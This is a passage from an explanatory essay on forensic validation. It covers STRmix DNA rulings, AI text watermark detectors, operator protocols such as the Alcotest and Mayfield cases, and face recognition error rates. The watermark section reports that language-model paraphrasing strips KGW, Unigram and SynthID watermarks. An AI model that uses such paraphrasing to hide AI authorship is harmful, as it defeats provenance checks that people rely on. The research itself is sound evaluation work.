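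The choice of program and hypotheses can also affect the likelihood ratio. Butler and colleagues describe a proficiency test in which participants received the same four-person mixture. They counted between three and five contributors, reported likelihood ratios from 10² to 10²⁸, and wrongly excluded true contributors seven times. They used several programs and different hypotheses, so the differing counts were only part of the problem. Programs can also disagree when the hypotheses are the same. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* reports mostly similar results from two programs, but for one contributor to a three-person mixture the ratios were 9,550 and 4 million. In contrast, when three laboratories ran STRmix with identical input files, hypotheses and numbers of contributors, more than 92 percent of their ratios agreed to within a factor of ten.

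Butler and colleagues conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the number depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. Since there is no correct value to compare a ratio of 500 million with, a laboratory can test only whether the program, used with its own staff and settings, tends to produce high ratios for people who contributed DNA to a sample and low ratios for people who did not.

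### Ways of leaving the tested range

A trusted operator can take a program outside its tested range in at least five ways, often without noticing:

- Input quality: the sample may have less DNA, or more damage, than those in the tests. Butler and colleagues cite a comparison of eight laboratories in which results were essentially identical, whatever the settings, once a contributor had supplied roughly 100 to 150 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Below that amount the laboratory's own tests matter much more.
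- Population: the program needs to know how common each allele is, and analysts usually have it assume that the contributors are unrelated. Relatives share more alleles than strangers do. A defence expert in the Ortiz case also testified that the risk of miscounting contributors is worse for African Americans and Hispanics.
- Settings: judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, cites FBI tests in which STRmix gave a ratio above 1 to 0.1 percent of people who had not contributed. When the analysts entered one contributor too many, the rate was 1.7 percent.
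- Task: the tests show how well a program indicates whose DNA is in a sample. They don't show how the DNA got there, and one person can carry another's DNA to an object after a handshake. A lawyer who presents the ratio as the strength of the evidence that the suspect held the gun has changed the task, even if the ratio is sound.
- Software version: an update can alter the calculation. Researchers who compared STRmix with another program, EuroForMix, found a coding error in the way EuroForMix handled stutter. Tests of a version with such an error may not describe the corrected one.

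A case sample almost never matches a test sample exactly, so analysts have to infer how well the software will perform on it. They interpolate when they estimate performance between tested conditions, and extrapolate when they estimate it beyond them. If a program works well with 100 picograms of DNA and with 300, it will probably work well with 200, unless there is some reason to expect a sudden change in between. There is much less reason for confidence at 20 picograms, because both tests used more DNA than that.

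When validation covers more than one condition, extrapolation is easy to mistake for interpolation. Suppose a laboratory has tested two-person mixtures with as little as 20 picograms of DNA, but four-person mixtures only with 400 picograms or more. A four-person mixture with 20 picograms is within the tested limits for both the number of people and the amount of DNA, but the laboratory has never tested anything like that combination.

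### What the tests have covered

PCAST reviewed this software in 2016. It accepted the evidence for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20 percent of the DNA, and expected the range to grow as laboratories published more tests. The STRmix developers responded with the study of 31 laboratories, which, according to Curiel, extended the range to five contributors with the same 20 percent minimum, provided there was enough DNA overall. The FBI separately tested mixtures of two to five people. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota examined both studies and accepted STRmix for up to four contributors.

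Some laboratories have since tested much smaller contributions. The New Jersey State Police used two- to four-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied as little as 2 percent of the DNA, or 6.25 picograms. But by June 2024 nobody had validated STRmix for six people, and most laboratories had stopped at four. Each of these limits applies to one program in one laboratory. Cybergenetics' *Fall Newsletter* (2025) describes the company's use of TrueAllele on a seven-person mixture and links to a 2019 validation study with up to ten contributors. That study can't extend the validated range of STRmix, which uses a different model.

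PCAST had also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run such tests. Lemieux thought the laboratories' data were independent enough, because analysts are employees who gain nothing if the software succeeds. This is partly right, since the analysts don't sell the program, but a laboratory that has already used it in hundreds of cases has an obvious reason to hope it works.

A false positive rate for this software is harder to interpret than one for fingerprints, because the program reports a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match. Researchers often count any ratio above 1 for a non-contributor as a false inclusion. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran STRmix and EuroForMix on 428 mixtures of two, three and four people. From this study, Lemieux takes a false inclusion rate of 1.35 percent overall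 and 2.76 percent for four-person mixtures. If there was about one test per contributor, the rate for two- and three-person mixtures must have been around 0.4 percent. The overall figure therefore overstates the rate for these easier mixtures about threefold and understates the rate for four-person mixtures by about half.

Lemieux refused to call these results errors. A person who did not contribute may happen to share alleles with someone who did, and a ratio slightly above 1 is then the correct output. That seems fair, but it means a better test has to take account of how large the ratios are. One is available. A result with a likelihood ratio of *x* is, by definition, *x* times less probable for a non-contributor than for a contributor. So if the ratios are right,

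probability that a non-contributor gets a ratio of *x* or more ≤ 1/*x*

No more than about one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If ten in 1,000 do, the program is overstating the evidence.

Researchers can check likelihood ratios in the thousands quite well. To check a ratio of a billion, they would need more than a billion comparisons or a statistical shortcut. Buckleton testified in the Caneiro case that STRmix had been tested in nine billion comparisons with non-contributors. A computer can easily produce such numbers, because it can invent as many non-contributors as needed and compare them all with the same mixture. In one study that Butler and colleagues describe, 265 DNA profiles yielded 56,857 comparisons with non-contributors. More comparisons of this kind would improve the estimate for those 265 profiles, but not for kinds of mixture that aren't among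 them.

### The dispute over "factor space"

Butler and colleagues call the full set of conditions likely to occur in casework the "factor space". It includes the number of contributors, the amount and quality of the DNA, each contributor's share of it, how many alleles the contributors have in common, and the laboratory's methods. Because performance depends on all of these, they consider it inappropriate to apply an overall statement of reliability to a specific case. Assessing a case requires results from known samples of similar complexity.

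The NIST reviewers could not find enough public data to make such an assessment themselves. Laboratories' published summaries often had graphs without the underlying ratios, and some left out the number of samples. Several laboratories invited the reviewers to inspect their records privately, but the reviewers declined, reasoning that the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

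Cybergenetics calls the factor-space approach "specious" and "ludicrous". It argues that scientists normally test each factor separately, which takes a few hundred experiments in total, while testing every combination of factors would take billions.

Testing nine factors separately, at ten levels each, takes 90 experiments, while testing every combination takes a billion. Butler and colleagues don't ask for every combination. They note that good results on samples harder than the case, with more contributors, less DNA or more damage, can give confidence in the software's result for the case, so one hard test can replace many easier ones. Varying several factors together is also practical. The public dataset PROVEDIt contains almost 25,000 DNA profiles, produced under 144 laboratory conditions, with up to five contributors and different amounts of DNA, mixture proportions and kinds of damage.

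Testing factors one at a time can also miss the most dangerous cases. Dropout may do little harm in a two-person mixture, as may shared alleles when there is plenty of DNA, but together they can completely hide a contributor in a mixture with many people and little DNA. A laboratory would miss this if it varied the amount of DNA only in two-person mixtures and the number of people only in samples with plenty of DNA.

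Cybergenetics is right, however, that a defence lawyer can always find some combination that nobody has tested. If courts required an exact match between the case and a test sample, they could never admit any DNA mixture. The reviewers do not say how similar the two must be, so a judge has to decide. The reviewers also allow for tests on harder samples, since success on difficult mixtures is good evidence about easier ones. This works only if one knows which samples are harder, and success on easy mixtures remains weak evidence about difficult ones.

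The company's own example supports the reviewers more than the company acknowledges. In *Maryland v. Williams*, the Baltimore police laboratory used TrueAllele on DNA from under a stabbing victim's fingernails and got a likelihood ratio of 400 million for the defendant. The defence relied on the NIST review. By Cybergenetics' account, Perlin showed the judge that this ratio was typical of more than 100 results in the laboratory's validation tests, and the judge admitted the evidence. Comparing a case with the laboratory's tests is close to what the reviewers recommend, and judges would look for this kind of resemblance under the proposed Rule 707. The comparison is most informative if the test samples also had a similar number of contributors and amount of DNA, because two very different samples can produce the same ratio.

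### Three rulings on STRmix

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the prosecution wanted to use DNA from a gun to show that the defendant had possessed it. The analyst attributed about 7 percent of the DNA mixture to him, well below the 20 percent that PCAST had accepted. The trial judge excluded the evidence in 2019, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. As Lemieux recounts, the appeals court held that the question was whether the method's reliability could be assessed, not whether the method was always right. The court put STRmix's accuracy above 99 percent and left doubts about small amounts of DNA to cross-examination.

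The appeals court had good reason to worry less about a large likelihood ratio, since it found that false inclusions mostly came with low ones. But the 99 percent accuracy figure is an average, and most of the samples behind it may have been easier than this one. The court needed the error rate for people who had supplied about 7 percent of a mixture, and cross-examination can't produce that rate if nobody has measured it.

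In the Ortiz case, police found a handgun during a traffic stop in San Diego. There were four people in the car, including the driver, the driver's mother and Francisco Ortiz. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors, and its manual treated six-person samples as unsuitable. The analyst counted five contributors to the DNA on the gun and got a ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The chart appeared to show twelve peaks at several loci, though, which would mean at least six people. The analyst dismissed two of the peaks as artefacts, but testified, "I can't say for certain it's not a six-person mixture."

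Nobody had told the analyst that a mother and daughter were in the car. A mother and daughter must share at least one allele at every locus, so one peak on the chart could have masked another even if the analyst was right about the artefacts. The swab also yielded only 450 picograms of DNA, less than the recommended 500, and testing used up some of that. Divided among five people, even the full 450 picograms averages 90 each, below the level at which the eight laboratories had agreed with one another.

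Curiel excluded the result. Ortiz had not disputed that STRmix is reliable for samples from up to five people, so the issue was whether the government had shown that this sample had no more than five contributors. Curiel held that it had not, and added that the evidence would be too misleading even if it met the standard for expert testimony. If jurors decided that there were six contributors, they would have to ignore the figure of 542 million, which would probably be very difficult.

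The prosecution also argued that a miscount would not matter. It said that entering too few contributors usually causes STRmix to miss people who did contribute rather than implicate people who didn't. Two studies gave this some support, but the FBI had tested it on only three samples, all of them three-person mixtures. By the formula for error-free tests, three clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to 63 percent. But in the San Diego laboratory's own tests, when analysts undercounted five-person mixtures, STRmix gave some non-contributors ratios above 1, the highest being 539.

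A ratio of 539 is about a million times smaller than 542 million, so the prosecution may have been right that a miscount could not explain the result. But it was extrapolating from mixtures of three, four and five people to one of six, and the pattern had already changed between four and five. Curiel also observed that if the number of contributors didn't matter, the laboratory could have run its six-person samples as five-person ones, which its manual did not allow.

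The judge's use of the counting studies is less convincing. The judge inferred that this analyst had probably undercounted, because analysts nearly always undercount six-person mixtures. That inference depends on how many mixtures that appear to have five contributors really have six. In the study of 31 laboratories, analysts correctly counted about 66 of the 182 five-person mixtures. Even if they had counted five people in all 65 six-person mixtures, only about half of the apparent five-person mixtures would have been undercounts, and the proportion in casework could be quite different. The ruling still seems right, because the government had to show that the analysis was more likely than not reliable. An even chance of being inside the tested range would not meet that burden, and the twelve peaks, the relatives and the shortage of DNA all lowered the chance.

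In the third case, *State v. Caneiro*, Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering a family of four, who were his relatives, in New Jersey. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix. The defence challenged both the program and its use on these samples. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge, Lemieux, admitted the results. He accepted that the main published validation study, from 2016, covered neither version. But the developers had tested each one, and Lemieux held that tests of one version can support another if the program works the same way. This is sensible if somebody has checked what the update changed.

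Lemieux distinguished hard limits, which a laboratory may not cross, from soft ones, where it should take care. Both laboratories had a hard limit of four contributors, and no sample exceeded it. Family members might have hidden one another's alleles, as in Ortiz, but one of them had a mutation that gave her an allele nobody else in the family had. The judge also found no evidence that any of these two- to four-person mixtures really contained five or six people. The number of contributors was therefore much more clearly within the tested range than it was for the San Diego sample.

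The ruling is weaker on small contributions. Bode Technology, the private laboratory in the case, had tested contributors down to 25 picograms and down to 5 percent of a mixture. Lemieux noted that no sample was below both limits, but a sample below either limit is outside the tested range. Bode had also tested only 14 mixtures with a contributor at around 5 percent. Even if all 14 results were correct, the true error rate for such mixtures could have been as high as 19 percent.

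Lemieux also found support in samples on which STRmix agreed with traditional analysis. On a pair of jeans from the defendant's home, for example, both methods pointed to the same person. That helps confirm the result for the jeans, but traditional analysis works best when a person's profile stands out clearly, so such agreement is little evidence of STRmix's accuracy on the faint contributors in dispute. The judge left questions about those contributors to cross-examination.

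All three courts accepted that STRmix is generally reliable. They disagreed about who should bear the risk when a sample may lie outside the tested range. Curiel required the prosecution to show that the sample was within that range, while the Gissantaner appeals court and Lemieux left much of the question to the jury. Curiel's approach fits the wording of Rule 702(d) better, because a jury that has heard a figure in the millions has no good way to work out what that figure would be under untested conditions.

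### Watermark detectors

Error rates for tools that detect AI-written text vary even more between conditions. Some AI developers add a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, KGW, the model slightly favours words from a secret list that changes with each preceding word. A detector counts the favoured words and reports a watermark if there are too many to be a coincidence. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested KGW, a simpler variant called Unigram, and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text against the standards that courts apply to scientific evidence.

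For each method they generated 30 watermarked texts and ran the detector before anyone had altered them. They also ran it on human-written texts without a watermark, which a language model had paraphrased:

| Method | Watermarked texts not detected | Unwatermarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text (open-source version) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

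The high miss rates are probably largely due to the texts being only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The KGW and Unigram detectors required the count of favoured tokens to be at least four standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If the secret list of favoured tokens covers half the vocabulary, a 50-token text needs 40 of them to pass, or 80 percent. A 500-token text needs 295, or 59 percent, which a slight preference for those tokens can produce much more easily. A miss rate from short texts is therefore a poor guide to the rate for long ones. The SynthID figure has a different explanation, because its detector can also return "uncertain", and it did so for all 24 texts it failed to identify.

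The SynthID results also depended heavily on the threshold. Moving it by 10 percent changed 93.6 percent of the verdicts, because nearly all the scores lay close together. An expert could hardly tell a court that a text was watermarked if a slightly different, equally justified threshold would have given another answer.

Tamim and Khan then had a language model paraphrase the watermarked texts while keeping their meaning. Among texts where the detector had originally found a watermark, it missed the watermark in all 100 paraphrases for KGW, all 41 for Unigram, and 58 of the 59 for SynthID. There is less evidence here than these counts suggest, because the 100 KGW paraphrases came from only nine original texts. Even nine independent failures would be consistent with the watermark surviving in up to 28 percent of texts. Still, paraphrasing clearly takes these detectors far from the conditions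 in which they work best, and a student or office worker might do it just to improve the wording.

Other researchers' results, cited by Tamim and Khan, show how much detection rates can vary. In those tests, SynthID-Text detected 99.8 percent of unaltered watermarked texts, compared with 20 percent in Tamim and Khan's own tests. Under the same attack, KGW detected 86 percent of the texts from one language model and 33 percent of those from another. A detective with a suspicious message usually won't know which model, if any, wrote it or whether somebody reworded it afterwards, and so can't tell which of these rates applies.

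## The operator as part of the method

Two analysts can run the same program on the same DNA sample and get different results because one of them counted four contributors and the other five. A validation study therefore measures how the people in it worked as well as how the software performed. PCAST also asks for validity as applied, meaning proof that the operator reliably carried out the method and reported its result in the particular case.

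### What PCAST asks of the examiner

An examiner must have shown, in tests with known answers, that he or she can apply the method reliably, and must also have applied it reliably in the case. Other scientists can check the work in the case only if they can see the procedures, the results and the laboratory notes. In the report, the examiner should give the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, show that the samples behind those figures are relevant to the case, and claim nothing that the figures don't support. For example, if a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, its users should not imply that their own rate is lower.

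PCAST wants proficiency tests, which test individual examiners, to cover the full range of difficulty in casework, since an analyst who can interpret one person's DNA may be unable to interpret a mixture. But testing companies face commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The president of the leading American testing company told a federal commission in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST therefore prefers blind tests, in which a supervisor slips test samples into ordinary casework, much as American airport security sends hidden weapons through its own checkpoints. Houston's crime laboratory was already using blind tests for firearms and chemistry in 2016, but PCAST thought it too early to require them everywhere.

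A clean personal record is fairly weak evidence of an analyst's accuracy. An analyst who passes 20 tests without an error could still have an error rate of up to 14 percent, according to the formula for error-free tests. Proficiency tests can identify an analyst who is bad at the job, but their results can't replace the method's error rate.

Ordinary mistakes can matter more than the reported statistics. PCAST notes that in DNA analysis, technical and human failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. If a laboratory mixes up samples in a way that implicates the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, a reported match can't have a likelihood ratio much above 10,000, even if the program reports a billion.

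### Why a changed procedure needs its own evidence

The case for treating the operator as part of the method goes like this:

1. A validation study measures how often people get the right answer when they follow a certain procedure with a tool.
2. The operator's choices belong to that procedure, because different choices about inputs, settings or when to give up can produce different answers.
3. The measured error rate is therefore a property of the whole procedure, and the tool is only one part of it.
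4. An operator who makes different choices is following a different procedure.
5. So the old error rate applies to the new procedure only if there is evidence that the change makes no important difference.

Many changes make no difference, and step 5 may need only modest evidence. For example, the comparison of eight DNA laboratories gives an analyst with a large sample good reason not to worry about the software's settings. A general assurance that the tool is good is not enough, because it came from tests of the old procedure.

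A laboratory can leave room for judgement when it validates an AI tool by letting its analysts use their discretion during the tests and scoring the results. Experienced staff may reasonably want that room, because no manual can foresee every case and a rigid rule might force a good analyst to do something foolish. A black-box study tests judgement along with everything else. In the FBI's fingerprint studies, for example, examiners decided for themselves whether a print was good enough to use, so that freedom was inside the tested range.

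On this argument, an analyst who departs from the procedure in an untested way cannot rely on the error rate measured for the original procedure. An analyst who sees a good reason to depart from it can still test the new procedure on samples with ground truth, or report the output only as an investigative lead.

### A skipped thermometer check

New Jersey police measure drivers' breath alcohol with the Alcotest, a machine made by Draeger. In 2008 the state's supreme court accepted its readings as evidence and required recalibration every six months. To calibrate it, a police coordinator heats alcohol solutions to about 34 degrees Celsius, the temperature of human breath, and the machine measures the vapour. The state's protocol required the coordinator to check the temperature with a NIST-traceable thermometer, which is one linked to the national standard through an unbroken chain of comparisons,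 each with a known uncertainty. If the temperature was more than 0.2 degrees off, the coordinator had to abort the calibration.

In 2016 prosecutors charged one coordinator, Marc Dennis, with skipping this check and certifying that he had done it. The state alleged that he had skipped it on three machines, but over the years he had calibrated machines used to test breath samples from 20,667 people. More than 13,000 of those cases ended in a guilty finding, according to a New Jersey Supreme Court order (2019). One defendant, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading.

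The state argued that the machine was reliable without the check. It said that two other probes measured the temperature, that no other state required the extra thermometer, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a result. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this argument, relying on the findings of Joseph Lisa, a retired judge it had appointed to hear the evidence. Lisa found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Draeger made and calibrated both of the other probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could make both inaccurate. Thomas Brettell, who wrote the protocol and later testified for the state, had included an independent thermometer for this reason.

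If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. But if a single supplier's mistake can disable them all, they will fail together as often as the supplier makes that mistake.

A defence expert testified that a solution one degree off would change the readings by 7 percent, enough to raise a true reading of 0.075 percent to about 0.080, the legal limit. (The court's opinion gives 0.082, which would take an error of about 9 percent.) At the expert's rate, the 0.2-degree tolerance keeps the error to about 1.4 percent. Without the thermometer, nobody could say how wrong a reading might be. The court did not find that any particular reading was wrong, and the state didn't have to show that the machine was infallible.

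The court's 2008 approval covered an Alcotest calibrated under Brettell's protocol, so a sound instrument alone wasn't enough. Leaving out a step created a new procedure, and the state had no measurements of its reliability. The rule that a failed check stops the whole calibration also counted against the state, because it suggested that the check wasn't redundant.

The New Jersey Supreme Court excluded readings from machines calibrated without the thermometer and ordered the state to notify everyone affected. It relaxed the five-year limit on challenging old convictions and vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had since died. It also urged the state to have coordinators write down the thermometer readings. A trustworthy record of those temperatures might have let the state separate the suspect calibrations from the good ones. An automatic log would be better, since someone willing to sign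 a false certificate could also write down a false temperature.

Because results could not easily be traced, courts were still working out which cases were affected years later. Thomas Zingis, convicted of drunk driving in 2018, faced a heavier sentence because of a 2012 conviction. He argued that the state had not shown that the earlier case was unaffected by Dennis's work. The prosecutor replied that Dennis had not affected that county and that Zingis had received no notice. But in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted findings that the state had failed to identify or notify everyone affected. It ordered prosecutors to look up each old breath test in a spreadsheet of 236,664 records and check the machine against 1,046 files on Dennis's calibrations. In Zingis's case, it took a special hearing, more than eleven years after the test, to establish from these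 records that Dennis had not calibrated the machine.

If the charge of false certification is true, Dennis did not act in good faith, so he was not a trusted operator in the sense used here. (Bloomberg Law's *No Mistrial for Fired NJ Trooper Over Jury Coercion Concerns* (2025) reports that his later conviction for official misconduct was for using his trooper ID to escape a traffic ticket while suspended.) But an honest colleague who forgot the thermometer would have left the machine in the same condition.

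### The Madrid fingerprint

The FBI examiners who misidentified Brandon Mayfield were skilled and were trying to get the right answer. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police sent the bureau a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. A database search returned 20 candidates, and an examiner decided the print belonged to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and a court-appointed expert also agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

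In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the two men's prints were unusually alike, with as many as ten points in a similar arrangement. After seeing these, the examiners began to reason backwards from Mayfield's print, finding further features in the murky crime-scene print because they could see them in his. They also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the crime-scene print didn't correspond to Mayfield's, so they attributed it to a separate touch, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

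The examiners needed Mayfield's print, but they looked at it too early. The Inspector General recommended that examiners write down the features of a crime-scene print before they compare it with anyone's.

The second examiner also knew what the first had concluded. The Inspector General did not find compelling evidence that this had mattered, partly because the court's expert had reached the same answer without any pressure to support a colleague. This reasoning is not very convincing, because the expert was independent of the FBI but knew its answer, having been asked by the court to review the bureau's identification.

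The examiners did not know that Mayfield was Muslim when they identified the print as his. By the time Spanish police reported on 13 April that it was not, the examiners had learned that he was Muslim and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that if the man had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a homely character in American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism. The Inspector General blamed the failure to reconsider mainly on the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence, but thought that these facts about Mayfield had contributed.

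In a 2006 experiment that PCAST cites, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original answer. The sample was tiny, though, and no comparison group judged old prints again without the story, so some examiners might have changed their minds anyway.

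PCAST also cites a 2011 study in which Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a rape case without the case details. The original analysts, who knew of other evidence against the suspect, had said that they could not exclude him. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and 4 found the sample inconclusive. But the 17 disagreed with each other despite having the same information, so the difficulty of the sample may explain part of the difference between their conclusions and the original one. In a 2009 experiment led by Glenn Langenburg, fingerprint examiners given biasing information even reached fewer wrong conclusions than a control group, though they also reached fewer definite conclusions overall.

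Case information seems to affect examiners, but nobody can say with much confidence how often it causes a false match. Laboratories don't have to settle this before acting. Keeping a confession from the person who compares the fingerprints takes little effort, and the confession could not have helped with the comparison.

### The parts of an operator protocol

An operator protocol is a set of written rules on which inputs to accept, which settings to use, what to record and when to stop. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a code of practice with legal force in England and Wales, is a good working model. The Regulator, a public official, can investigate laboratories and police units, issue compliance notices and ask a court for an injunction.

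The Regulator did not write the code specifically for AI. Gary Pugh (2024), in *Using AI in forensic science*, asked while Regulator whether AI could be validated and whether the practitioner was still in control. For an AI tool, a protocol that kept the practitioner in control would need at least seven parts:

- Input acceptance rules set the minimum quality and the permitted kinds of input. They stop an operator from applying an error rate measured on good samples to a bad one. The code requires a specification of what each method can and cannot be used for.
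- Fixed settings stop an operator from adjusting the tool until it gives the expected answer. If someone tries ten settings, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and reports any match, the combined rate could be as high as 10 percent.
- A version record ties each output to the exact software, model and settings that produced it. Without one, a laboratory may rely on tests of a different version, or find itself unable to trace the affected cases when a fault comes to light.
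- Shielding from case information prevents a confession or a colleague's opinion from influencing the result. It shouldn't cover everything. In the Ortiz case, the DNA analyst needed to know that a mother and daughter had been in the car. Someone who takes no part in the analysis should decide what to pass on.
- An independent repeat catches slips and unusual judgements. The second operator has to start from the original material without knowing the first result, because running the same prepared file through the same program may just reproduce the mistake.
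- A stop rule says when to report no result. It prevents an operator from pressing on with a hopeless sample, and it has to exist beforehand, since a useful-looking answer is hard to throw away.
- A standard report states the input, settings, version, relevant error rates and any departure from the protocol, so that a lawyer or judge doesn't mistake an out-of-range result for a routine one.

The code handles the last of these partly by requiring practitioners to declare in their reports whether they complied with the code. FCN's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026), a police guide, quotes the purpose of these declarations as helping the justice system identify risks and assess admissibility.

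A laboratory also has to test the protocol. The Forensic Science Regulator's code requires it to set the criteria for success before the experiments begin. If a method misses one, it has failed, and the laboratory must either abandon it or amend it and go through validation again, repeating whatever tests the change has undermined. The laboratory should also consider whether reusing the same samples would tune the method to those samples. This is a familiar problem in AI, where developers who keep adjusting a model against one test set can get an excellent score that doesn't carry over to new data.

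The code also lets staff use an unusual technique, provided it has its own procedure and some evidence that the procedure works. If a method is used no more than once every three months, staff must either keep practising on control samples or check the method on reference material before they work on the real sample. If the method is also outside the laboratory's formal accreditation, the laboratory must verify it again when twelve months have passed since its last use or any component has changed.

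The code does not yet apply to some activities, including speech and audio analysis. Approved drug-testing devices were also still exempt when *Regulator's notification 02-2026* (Forensic Science Regulator, 2026) announced a consultation on regulating them.

### Rules for people and limits in software

A developer can build some of these rules into the tool so that a busy operator can't forget them. STRmix already refuses obvious undercounts of contributors, and the Alcotest gives an error message instead of a reading when one of its control tests fails.

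Suppose a police department receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are too poor for its tool. Its staff recognise every poor image when they check, but they skip one check in five, so about 20 poor images get through. Software that always checks and detects 90 percent of poor images would let through only 10. It might also reject 5 percent of the 900 good images, or 45, which would do harm if one of them could have cleared somebody.

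The software's advantage disappears if operators work around its refusals. If they crop or sharpen half of the 90 rejected images until the software accepts them, 55 poor images get through instead of 10. The same could happen with edited photographs in face recognition. A permanent log should therefore record every refusal and every later attempt to submit the same material. An override should require a second person's approval and appear in the report.

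Software can check only what it has data on. It can measure the resolution of a photograph or the amount of DNA in a sample, but it can't detect from the file that two of the people who may have touched a gun are related, or that a detective plans to present a lead as proof. Software should therefore enforce the limits it can measure, and people should judge the rest and record their decisions.

### Whether people follow protocols

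The evidence on compliance comes mostly from scandals. PCAST cites an estimate that at least fifty major American laboratories reported problems such as fraud, failed proficiency tests, destroyed evidence or misleading testimony between 2005 and 2011. Twenty-eight of them held national accreditation. In North Carolina, investigators found that state laboratory agents had withheld or distorted evidence helpful to defendants in more than 230 cases over 16 years. These figures show that written rules and accreditation don't guarantee compliance, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary analysts skip a step. Nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many cases the laboratories handled correctly.

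The Forensic Science Regulator requires laboratories to audit each method at least once every four years, including records of individual cases. An audit can find missing paperwork, but it would have had difficulty catching a coordinator who signed for a temperature check he had not done. Blind testing would work better. A supervisor could mix 100 inputs that break the acceptance rules into normal work and count how many the operators reject. If they accepted 15, the laboratory would have an estimate of how often its staff leave the tested range. Neither the developer's validation study nor an ordinary proficiency test can provide that estimate.

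## Face recognition: from test accuracy to wrongful arrest

Police mostly use face recognition to find investigative leads. The best programs now make very few mistakes on good photographs, yet police have jailed innocent people for months after a search picked out the wrong face. Much of the trouble has come from the pictures officers submitted and from what they did with the names the searches returned.

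### From a picture to a name

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database. Together with the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, it gives a good picture of how a search works:

1. An operator chooses a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person. It often comes from a security camera, a phone or social media.
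2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers. Pictures of one person should have similar templates, and pictures of different people should not.
3. The software compares this template with the template of every photograph in the gallery, the collection it searches. The UK database has about 19 million photographs of people in police custody.
4. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the system has a threshold, the software drops every photograph that scores below it.
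5. The remaining photographs form a candidate list, with the most similar face first.
6. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether any of them shows the same person.
7. An investigating officer reviews the match, looks for other evidence and decides whether to make an arrest.

As in the bloodstain example, enough comparisons will produce false matches even when the error rate is very low. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of different people in a million, and the gallery contains ten million people:

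10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates

If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates. If he isn't in the gallery, none of the ten candidates is the culprit. The software would need a false positive rate of one in a billion to produce only one false candidate in every 100 searches of this gallery.

A search can also run without a threshold, in which case the software returns the most similar faces in the gallery, however poor the resemblance. NIST (2021) calls this use "investigation" and a search with a threshold "identification". In investigation mode, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery always returns the wrong people. If police run 1,000 investigation searches and the culprit is in the gallery in 400 of them, the top candidate will be an innocent person in the other 600, or 60 percent of the total, even if the software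 always ranks the culprit first when he is there. A test of the software's hit rate would not detect these errors.

### What the tests cover

NIST runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of the latest one-to-many test, which measures searches of a gallery. According to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the largest gallery held 12 million identities, and the company's error rate on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Error rates were already low in the July 2024 results, in which an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15 percent of searches (ID Tech, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024).

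These results cover mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings and kiosks. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that NIST sets the threshold for identification searches so that only 0.3 percent of searches for people outside the gallery return a candidate. A detective who searches without a threshold can't rely on that figure, and one with a blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera can't rely on the 0.15 percent either. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to "mostly excellent cooperative live-capture mugshot images", taken with an attendant present, and warned that other conditions would give worse results.

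The UK test also used good images. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 people, most of them actors and extras and the rest police cadets. It hid them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. Some of the probe images were selfies or outdoor pictures, but every face was in focus and fully visible. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then removed each person's own photograph from the gallery and counted how often a search returned somebody else:

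| Threshold | Right person returned | False candidate returned, all searches | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
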